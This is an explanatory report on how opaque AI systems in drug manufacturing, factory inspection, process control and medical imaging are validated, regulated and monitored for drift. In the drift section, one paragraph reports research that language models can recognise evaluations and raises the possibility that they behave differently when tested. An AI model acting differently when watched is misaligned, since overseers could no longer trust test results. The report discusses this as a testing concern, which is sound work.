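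A guardrail works best where a simple program can detect a wrong answer. If a language model proposes a sterilisation temperature, a few lines of code can block any value outside the validated range, though a value inside the range can still be wrong for that batch. If the model assesses whether an incident was serious, no simple rule can check its answer, and the guardrail would probably be another model that needs its own tests.

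The experts who answered weren't a neutral panel. EMA invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers for three industry and professional associations as leading all six topics. These associations know the production lines best, but many of their members would also benefit from looser rules.

In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on November 4, so the exclusions could change before it binds manufacturers. EMA has said that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, but it hasn't committed to allowing it.

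### Influence and consequence in the FDA's framework

The FDA has proposed a more graduated approach to AI models that support decisions about drugs, including in manufacturing. The company defines the model's context of use, then assesses its risk from two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts in the decision compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious a wrong decision would be. The company needs stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

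On the vial line, a network that alone decides which vials to ship has high influence, and missing a glass fragment has serious consequences. If inspectors examine every vial the network accepts, its influence falls. If the network checks only for scuffed labels, the consequences of an error are less serious. The same network could therefore need different amounts of testing in the three arrangements. ISPE recommended that EMA consider a graduated approach like this one.

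It solves the problem of the cleaning schedule, which would get a moderate rating instead of an all-or-nothing one. But, as with the FDA's grid for generative medical devices, a manufacturer can't tell from such a rating how many vials to test or how many misses to allow. The no-decrease clause at least gives the European manufacturer a minimum. The best rule would use the FDA's factors to determine how much evidence a company needs and current performance to set the minimum.

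Both approaches also give credit for human involvement. A company could lower a model's rated influence, but not its actual influence, by adding an inspector who accepts nearly everything the model passes. European manufacturers would at least have to monitor that inspector, and the FDA's rating should depend on how many of the model's errors the inspector catches.

The FDA published the framework as a draft guidance in 2025, and Arnold & Porter still called it a draft in March 2026. Even the final version would be a recommendation, whereas the EU annexes are regulation, as IFPMA points out. IFPMA also worries that the FDA and EU approaches are diverging. An early EMA paper on process models referred to the engineering standard that the FDA also uses, but a later version dropped the standard's terminology.

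### What the FDA has enforced so far

On April 2, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026) to a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. ECA Academy's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* calls it the first such letter relating to AI. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. PharmTech (2026) reports that the FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

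The company hadn't validated its process either. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), it told the FDA that it didn't know the law required validation because its AI tool had never flagged the requirement. It has since stopped making drugs. Checking the documents' wording would not have revealed the omission, since each document could have been accurate while the most important one was missing. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

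The case involved paperwork, so it shows little about how the FDA would treat a well-tested inspection model, but the letter's wording could still affect such a model. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the letter requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, later repeated the requirement and added that an expert must clear the output before anyone acts on it.

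Read literally, the requirement would make automatic inspection pointless. If a line fills 400 vials a minute and a person needs ten seconds to check one, the manufacturer would need 67 people to keep up with the model. The FDA was addressing agents that write documents and probably didn't intend this result. National Law Review raises the question of whether the amount of review could shrink as a tool's validated reliability grows. Allowing this would give manufacturers a reason to test their models thoroughly. Without a clear answer, quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less, however good the test results are.

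## How are opaque systems checked on production lines and in dangerous machines?

Factories outside the drug industry use opaque systems to inspect parts, adjust processes and protect people from machines. If an inspection model passes a bad bolt, someone may still find it before it does harm. A controller that overheats a reactor may leave the operators only seconds to react, and if a camera fails to detect a hand in a press, nobody can undo the injury. Manufacturers therefore need different evidence for each task.

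### A run of a million parts

Suppose a factory makes a million parts, of which 0.1% are defective. Its inspection model misses 2% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rejects | 980 | 9,990 | 10,970 |
| Model accepts | 20 | 989,010 | 989,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Twenty defective parts escape, about 20 per million accepted, and the factory rejects 9,990 good ones.

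The factory can check the miss rate by mixing parts with known defects, or seeded defects, into the ordinary ones on the line. If the system catches all of 149 seeded defects, its miss rate is at most 2% with 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Defects are so rare among accepted parts that confirming the escape rate by sampling would require inspecting roughly 148,000 of them without finding a defect, which would take over 1,200 hours at 30 seconds a part.

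Seeding measures only the miss rate, but the number of escapes also depends on how many defects the process produces. If a worn tool raises the defect rate to 0.5%, 100 defective parts will escape even though the model's miss rate hasn't changed.

The method also depends on seeded defects resembling real ones. Suppose technicians scratch the test parts by hand, but a fifth of the real defects are fine cracks from heat treatment. If the model misses 2% of the scratches and half of the cracks, 116 of every 1,000 defective parts escape, instead of the 20 expected from the seeded test, which includes no cracks.

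*Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026) describes a system that found every defect in its test data without a false alarm. The paper notes that real defects are hard to gather and that production lines differ, so tuning can continue on site. The buyer would have to repeat the seeded test after each adjustment. Parts that customers send back are especially useful for that test because the model has already missed them.

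The scoring rule also matters. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) counts a defective test vial as detected if the machine rejects it in at least seven of ten runs. A vial that meets this standard could still have a 30% chance of escaping detection in a single run.

A factory might have an inspector recheck the reject bin to recover the 9,990 good parts in it. Only 9% of the parts in the bin are defective. If she passes 5% of the defective parts, she releases 49 of them, more than twice as many as the model missed. The seeded parts should therefore go through the recheck too.

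### Fuel injector needles at Bosch

Good results on public test images are common, but *Flow Mismatching* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, warns that they don't establish that a method suits a production process. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch Limited in India uses in series production.

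The system inspects fuel injector needles. A motor turns each needle through a full circle while two cameras take 18 pictures each. One network marks flaws on the seat, the part that has to seal, and another looks for needles that are bent or misaligned. The system then applies fixed rules to the flaws on the seat to reach a decision. For example, the rules ignore marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels and allow one flaw smaller than 18 by 18 pixels on the sealing line, but not two. The rules come from Bosch's existing quality standards, with millimetres converted to pixels.

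| | Reject if either network finds anything | With the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Defective needles caught | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Good needles rejected | 159 of 276 (57.6%) | 30 of 276 (10.9%) |

The system also took 27.3% less time per needle than manual inspection. It caught all 104 defective needles, which puts an upper bound of about 2.8% on its miss rate. To support a 2% bound, Bosch would need to test 45 more defective needles without a miss. The false rejection rate is still high and would mean rejecting about 109,000 good parts in the run of a million.

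The seat network found only 37% of the labelled flaws in single pictures. Krishnaraj and Chopade explain that reflections can hide a flaw from one angle but not from the next. If each of the 18 pictures gave an independent 37% chance of finding a flaw, the network would miss only about one flaw in 4,300. If a flaw were visible in only three of them, the network would miss a quarter of such flaws. Neither calculation can replace a test on whole needles, so the results from the 104 needles matter more than the 37%.

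An engineer can trace a rejection on the seat to a particular rule, but not why the network detected a flaw. The rules also depend on the network's measurements. For the flaws it found, the network drew boxes with an average overlap score of 0.71 with the correct boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. A box with that score could be centred correctly but 16% too small in each direction. A 33-pixel flaw would then measure 28 pixels, which is within the limit for most of the seat. Engineers could find out how often this happens by testing needles with flaws just over the limits.

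### Confining a controller nobody can follow

A process controller is harder to test than an inspection model because each of its decisions changes the conditions for the next. Many plants use PID control, which sets a valve based on the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Others use model predictive control (MPC), which plans several moves ahead with a mathematical model of the process. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, often in a simulator, to choose the moves that earn the highest score. According to *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), controllers trained this way often outperform conventional ones in simulation but rarely reach production in safety-critical processes.

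Part of the difficulty is that a plant usually needs its limits to hold at every moment, while most methods for constrained reinforcement learning address limits that hold only on average (*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025). A controller with an acceptable average may still exceed a temperature limit 0.1% of the time, which is about 86 seconds a day.

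An engineer can test an inspection system by planting a scratched bolt on the line, but she can't set off a runaway reaction to test a controller. She can instead limit what the controller does. A few lines of conventional code could keep a steam valve between 20% and 60% open, whatever the network outputs, and ordinary tests can verify that code. This limit isn't enough by itself, because a permitted setting can still be dangerous if it lasts too long.

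The plant therefore also needs a monitor that measures the process itself and can shut it down. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) describes how plants layer such protection. If normal control fails, an alarm first prompts the operator to act. A safety system then shuts the process down automatically, and a mechanical shutdown is the last layer.

These layers help only if they fail independently. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry* defines a common cause failure as one in which the same cause disables two or more separate channels. If the controller loses control of the temperature once a year and the monitor fails to respond one time in 100, the plant has an accident about once a century. But if a tenth of those losses of control come from a faulty thermometer that the controller and the monitor share, the monitor misses all of them, and the plant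 has an accident about every nine years.

A plant that can't stop when the monitor intervenes also needs a simpler fallback controller to take over. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a fallback that engineers already know will reach its goal, though perhaps inefficiently, and adds a learned controller to improve performance. The guarantee comes from the fallback, so it doesn't require proving anything about the opaque learned controller.

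With these protections, engineers can assume that the network might issue the worst permitted command at any moment, and then verify that the plant survives it. They still have to establish several things:

- **The monitor acts early enough.** If the worst permitted command heats the reactor by 2 °C a second and cooling takes ten seconds to work, the monitor has to act at least 20 °C below the dangerous temperature.
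- **The fallback can recover.** A PID controller tuned for normal operation may not cope with the state in which the network leaves the plant.
- **The monitor isn't needed too often.** A network that saves energy by running close to the limits might trigger the monitor ten times a year instead of once. With the same monitor, accidents would be ten times as frequent.

None of this shows that the controller makes good paper or saves energy, but the plant can measure both in normal operation.

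### Deciding which controllers to try

Jang and colleagues propose a test for whether a trained controller should run at all. Their method tries the controller in a simulator with noisy sensors, delays and drift, concentrating on conditions near the border between success and failure. It then estimates the risk that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of expected plant conditions. A safety margin, calibrated on 500 other controllers, allows for underestimates. If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, the method approves the controller. If the estimate alone is above 5%, it rejects the controller. Otherwise, it abstains and the plant uses conventional control.

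Jang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated paper mill and on Tennessee Eastman, a public simulation of a chemical plant. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a decision on 88.6% of controllers and needed about half as many simulated runs as the alternatives.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Under it, a new controller has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only 20% of controllers, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if the new controller comes from the same population as the 500, the calibration uses fresh test conditions, and those conditions match those in which the plant will operate.

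Even a "safe" controller may fail in up to 5% of the test conditions. That rate might be tolerable in the paper mill if a fallback is ready, because the constraints there concern the weight and moisture of the paper, but it would be far too high for a reactor that could explode. The method can help a plant choose which controllers to try, but the plant would still need the limits and the monitor.

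### Integrity levels

A safety function is something a machine does to protect people, such as stopping a press when a hand breaks a light beam. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The level depends on the average probability of failure when needed for functions that are rarely needed, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the first set of ranges below, and a poster from PR electronics gives both. The last two columns show how much failure-free testing would support the least demanding figure in each range with 95% confidence.

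| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests without a failure | Years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 | 34,000 |

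A 1% miss rate would be very good for a model that reads scans but far too high for a network that guards a busy robot. If workers enter the robot's area 50 times a day, the network misses one entry every two days on average. That is about 0.02 dangerous failures an hour, 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

Having volunteers walk towards a stationary robot 299 times, as SIL 2 would require, seems feasible, but the tests are far from independent if the same five people do them all in the same overalls and the same light. A real worker might be kneeling, or carrying a sheet of metal that hides most of her body.

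Learned components also fit badly with the rest of the standard. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 and its sister standards set maximum failure probabilities for random faults, such as a relay that sticks. They rely on prescribed development methods to guard against systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as stopping when someone comes within a metre, to the lines of code that implement it. A network has no such lines, so a reviewer can't confirm this way that it will recognise a kneeling worker.

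*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), which concerns road vehicles, argues that testing a learned model doesn't indicate the same level of safety as testing ordinary software. It attributes this to non-determinism, but a fully deterministic network has the same problem. Testers of ordinary software can work out which inputs follow the same path through the code and try a few from each group, but they don't know which pictures a network will treat alike.

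### What the new standards propose

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) separates three uses of AI. A network may be part of the safety function, as when a camera replaces the light beam on a press. It may control equipment that a conventional safety function guards, as when a network steers a robot and a light beam stops the robot. Or engineers may use AI to help design a conventional safety function.

The conventional guard, a light beam, is the easiest to justify because the manufacturer can assess it by established methods without relying on the network. The manufacturer could also add a camera that can stop the robot sooner but can't override the beam. If the camera misses someone, the beam still works, so the main drawback is unnecessary stops. If the camera replaces the beam, the manufacturer has to establish the network's failure rate.

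TR 5469 describes risks and available methods. ISO/IEC is developing a more detailed series, TS 22440, with Part 1 on requirements, Part 2 on guidance and Part 3 on examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that Part 2 keeps the same three uses. BSI says the work includes details on machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on April 11, 2026.

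### When an outside body has to assess the machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, a date corrected from January 14, according to IBF Solutions. It requires an outside "notified body", as for medical devices, to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Such systems built into a machine also require a notified body, but it has to assess only those systems, not the whole machine. The body can examine a sample of the design, check each unit, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system.

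The regulation doesn't make clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model whose weights are fixed after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the model evolved during training. The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that it doesn't. If the consultancy is right, an outside body must assess a crane's overload monitor that uses such a model. Otherwise, the manufacturer can do the assessment.

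The difference matters less for a camera that detects people. Under the narrow reading, the manufacturer may assess the camera without an outside body only if it follows harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to comply with its law, and those standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that harmonised machinery standards on AI aren't available yet, so the manufacturer would probably need an outside body anyway.

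For self-evolving control systems, the European Union also requires some of the protections described above. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. The regulation requires that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations, but it doesn't set a failure probability, so the outside body has to judge whether the manufacturer's tests are sufficient.

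In July 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028, so the regulation may apply without them for more than 18 months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers can be seriously injured or killed if AI systems in machinery fail. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

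Under the same law, AI used solely for quality control isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that checks the paint on car doors clearly falls outside the high-risk rules, but one that checks brake discs for cracks may fall under them, because a cracked disc it accepts could fail on the road.

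## How would anyone notice that an approved system had stopped working?

A regulator that clears a model for reading medical scans, or an outside body that approves a factory safety camera, has seen test results for one version of the software on particular cases and equipment. The software, cases or equipment can change while the approval remains in force.

### How a passed test goes out of date

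The cases a system handles may change after approval, for example if a hospital opens a clinic for older patients or a factory buys steel from another mill. According to *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026), new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns keep changing what a good carpet looks like, so engineers have to update the model's examples of "normal" on a schedule.

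Equipment and working practices can change while the cases stay the same. If nurses start entering vital signs at the end of a shift instead of at the bedside, a model that reads the records gets older measurements in the same fields.

The software can change too. Hospitals usually know when they install an update, but a new version can score the same images differently, as the Norwegian comparison of two Transpara versions showed (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*), so they may need a new cut-off. A change in a foundation model that another company supplies is harder to notice. If the supplier alters the model but not the connection to it, the device's maker may not know that its product now gives different answers. The maker can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version and rerunning its own tests every day.

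A system may behave differently during a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use far better than chance. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, but testers can guard against the possibility by mixing unmarked test cases into ordinary work.

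### An upgrade to the mammography machines

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* documents a case of drift at a breast screening service in Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI system, Mia, on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019, so the results did not affect anyone's care. The images came from five X-ray units of the same make and model. The software on four of these units changed from version 1.7 to 1.8 at different times during that period.

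| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Women the AI system would recall, by month | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| Women the first human reader would recall, by month | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |

The AI system hadn't changed. Its recall rate jumped on each unit when that unit was upgraded, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to be the cause. The human readers did about as well as before, so their results would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found the cause in the image headers, which record how each image was made. The vendor then set separate cut-offs for the two versions, 0.27 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

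In live use, this fault would have been hard to overlook, because recalls would have tripled. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the system would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, and the staff might have mistaken the drop in recalls for an improvement.

Performance can also decline gradually. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in live use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their cut-offs during that time, but the AUC of a sepsis model fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and that of an imaging model from 0.86 to 0.79.

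In a third model, which predicted transfers to intensive care, the AUC barely changed in the first six months (0.82 to 0.81), but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Meanwhile, a ward that acted on every predicted risk above 20% would have been acting on the wrong patients.

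These losses were associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. The study covers one organisation and can't prove that the missing data caused the decline.

### Printed sticks and packed bottles

Public accounts of drift in factories are less detailed, partly because companies keep their data confidential. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes a model that inspected logos and text printed on wooden popsicle sticks. Its performance showed a "severe degradation" during on-site testing, and the researchers collected 356 images from the period when this happened. Another model, which checked glass bottles packed in boxes, also performed poorly on some images from its site.

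Both failures appeared before the factories had to rely on the models. A factory can also investigate a bad period quickly and still hold back the products. If an inspector labels 356 pictures from that period, the factory can estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points.

### Five checks and what gets past them

The easiest check compares incoming data with the data from the original tests. It needs no reference standard, so software can do it every day. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built. The software sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting goes outside its earlier range, and the team gets a weekly email showing how many times each algorithm ran.

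That number dropped to zero for two of the algorithms. In one case, somebody had changed the description of an image series, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, the technical systems had changed. Counting inputs would also have exposed a failure in a Scottish screening study in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI system. An accuracy check on the remaining women could have looked normal.

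Input checks can cover patients as well as equipment. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, used them to detect changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory assays without any outcome data. Such checks can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. After a vaccination campaign, for example, the same cough and fever may point to a different illness, even though every value is in its usual range.

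The next check is how often the system flags a case. In the trial run of Google's mammography system, described earlier, staff reviewed this rate after about two weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team raised the cut-offs long before anyone knew which women had cancer. Smaller changes take longer to distinguish from ordinary variation. The CUSUM chart, one of the methods reviewed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, adds up the differences from the expected rate, so a small but persistent excess eventually crosses a limit.

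When defects or diseases are rare, the flag rate is a poor guide to how many the system misses. The earlier factory's model misses 2% of defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. In a batch of 10,000 parts, ten of them defective, it rejects about 110. If its miss rate rises to 50%, it rejects about 105. The number of rejects varies by about ten between such batches anyway, so the plant wouldn't notice from the reject count that half of its defective parts were getting through.

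Rerunning a fixed challenge set on a schedule is the best way to detect changed software. Even one different answer from a static, deterministic model is a reason to investigate. But a hospital's stored scans never pass through its new scanner, so rerunning them would not have revealed the effect of the upgrade in Scotland. A factory can also test its current lamp and camera by sending the same physical parts down the line each time. Neither test helps if the system recognises the challenge set or if the set lacks new kinds of defects.

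Experts can also review random samples of recent cases, which reflect the current equipment and patients. But as the earlier example of reviewing 300 conversations a month showed, samples of that size often contain no rare errors, and reviewers may miss any that do appear.

Software can reduce the experts' workload. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a group of other models to check a system that detects bleeding in the skull, without access to its inner workings, and to estimate how much confidence each of its answers deserved. They tested this on 2,919 studies. The method can't catch mistakes that all the models share. In industry, *Time to Retrain?* (2024) presents a way to detect when the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed. On one company's data, it was 57.1% more precise than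 the leading alternative and used 99% fewer labels.

The last check links each output to what eventually happened to the patient. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends pathology results or final outcomes as the ideal standard. This is the most direct check, but also the slowest. In Kopanitsa's study, transfers to intensive care were known after one to three days, but confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. The hospital also doesn't learn what happened to patients who go elsewhere.

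### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose a scan model had a sensitivity of 90% when the hospital bought it, and it has since dropped to 80%. The hospital wants a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The number of patients with cancer it needs is

(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

At a prevalence of 0.5%, that means 69 ÷ 0.005 = 13,800 examinations. The table gives the same calculation for other drops, at a hospital that does 20,000 examinations a year.

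| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Patients with cancer needed | Examinations | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 4,000 | 2.4 months |
| 80% | 69 | 13,800 | 8.3 months |
| 85% | 253 | 50,600 | 2.5 years |

These times assume that the hospital eventually finds every missed cancer, and they don't include the wait for those cancers to appear. If the wait is two years, the hospital detects the drop to 80% about two years and eight months after it happens. By then the model will have missed about 27 more cancers than it would have at 90%.

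If the hospital finds only half of the cancers the model misses, it may never notice that the model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. Of every 100 patients with cancer, the model now flags 80, and the hospital later learns of ten of the 20 it missed. The hospital therefore calculates a sensitivity of 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, which is almost the same as the original 90%.

Ten such hospitals could collect 13,800 examinations in under four weeks by pooling their data, but averaging could then hide a fault at one of them. Small groups of patients are even harder to monitor. The researchers who tested Google's system found that two months of data from two services were not enough to check whether it was fair to different groups. They estimate that the check would need roughly 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. For rare diseases, delays like these weaken the case for accepting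 less evidence before approval in return for closer monitoring, a trade the FDA has asked about.

### When treatment hides the answer

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive quickly, because people act on the system's predictions. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis without early treatment. The software flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 80.

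| | Doctors ignore the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The software is equally good in both columns, but it looks much worse when doctors use it well. A hospital that saw its figures drop from the first column to the second might switch off software that was preventing 40 cases of sepsis. If it retrained the model on the new records, the model would learn to rate patients with these warning signs as fairly safe, as happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

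The bias can also make the software look better than it is. In the evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert could prompt the tests and antibiotics that made it count as correct. When both biases are present, the hospital can't tell from the records alone whether the software is better or worse than it looks.

One remedy is to check the alert against something that treatment can't change, such as a blood sample taken before the first antibiotic. This works for only some patients, because many people with sepsis have no bacteria in their blood. The hospital could also withhold the alert from a small random share of patients whose scores are close to the cut-off and compare outcomes. Doctors would reasonably refuse this for patients at high risk. The problem is much smaller for a scan model, because a biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, whatever treatment follows.

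### Changing a model under an agreed plan

Retraining may fix a model that has drifted, but it also produces new weights that nobody has tested. In the US, a manufacturer can agree on some updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, then make them without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

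In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the risks. It can release an updated version under the plan only if retesting shows that the device meets the plan's acceptance criteria on test data kept separate from the training data. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as a new medical purpose, may need a new application. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that both the US and European rules allow updates without re-approval only if the manufacturer describes its data collection and retraining and monitors quality in real use.

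In the retest, testers should examine the cases that only the old version got right, as well as the overall score. Suppose both versions get 900 of 1,000 test cases right, but the new one fixes 40 of the old one's errors and makes 40 others. If most of the new errors involve small tumours, patients are worse off.

These plans cover changes to the AI device but not to everything around it. In Scotland, the X-ray units got new software while the AI system stayed the same. A hospital can account for such changes by retesting the AI system after any equipment upgrade and running it silently until its flag rate on the new images looks right.

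### Who is watching now

Most US hospitals report some monitoring. A brief from the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those, 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, and 82% checked its accuracy, according to Healthcare Dive. But fewer did so for all or most of their models. The survey's response rate was 51%, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*, and hospitals that monitor well may have been more willing to answer. A single check after installation could also count as evaluation, so the 79% figure is weak evidence that a hospital would notice a decline two years later.

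Fang and colleagues write that hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored after deployment. Even the Mayo Clinic, which started building its programme in 2019, began monitoring in earnest only in 2024. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* lists obstacles in Europe, including a lack of standard definitions for audits, too little statistical expertise outside academic centres, and too few databases that link AI outputs to patients' outcomes.

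It is often unclear whose job monitoring is. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is named after this problem. In the US survey, nearly three quarters of hospitals held several groups accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more. Involving several groups may bring in useful expertise, but each may assume another is checking the flag rate. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to make one named person responsible.

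Manufacturers must legally monitor their devices after sale, but there is little public evidence of how well they do it. They can count software failures remotely and compare how often the system flags cases at different hospitals, which no single hospital can do. But hospitals keep the biopsy results, so a manufacturer can't measure sensitivity unless the hospitals share those results.

### Reporting a failure and stopping the system

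British hospitals can report problems to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report independently of the vendor, and to include events that almost caused an injury or affected a diagnosis. In the US, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. Manufacturers in the EU report serious incidents to national authorities.

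Incident reports work well for sudden, visible failures, such as software attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan, but poorly for drift. At the hospital with 100 cancers a year, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises missed cancers from 10 to 20. Each miss looks like the kind everybody expected from an imperfect system, so staff have little reason to report it.

A hospital can stop using a system without waiting for a regulator, and a factory can stop its line. Manufacturers start most device recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In the EU, national authorities can require a manufacturer to withdraw a device from the market, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw the device's certificate.

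Switching off a system is practical only if someone can take over its work. In Scotland, two people still read every mammogram, so the service could have switched off a faulty AI reader the same day. A hospital that had cut its radiologists' hours because the software cleared half of the scans would face a backlog, and might keep using the software even after it had begun to doubt it.

The hospital also has to find the patients whom the system may already have harmed. Since October 2024, British rules have required an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, including the current version and the year it was installed. This helps, but staff can't identify which scans to reread from the year alone. They also need the exact date of each change, and the software version, scanner and score for every result.
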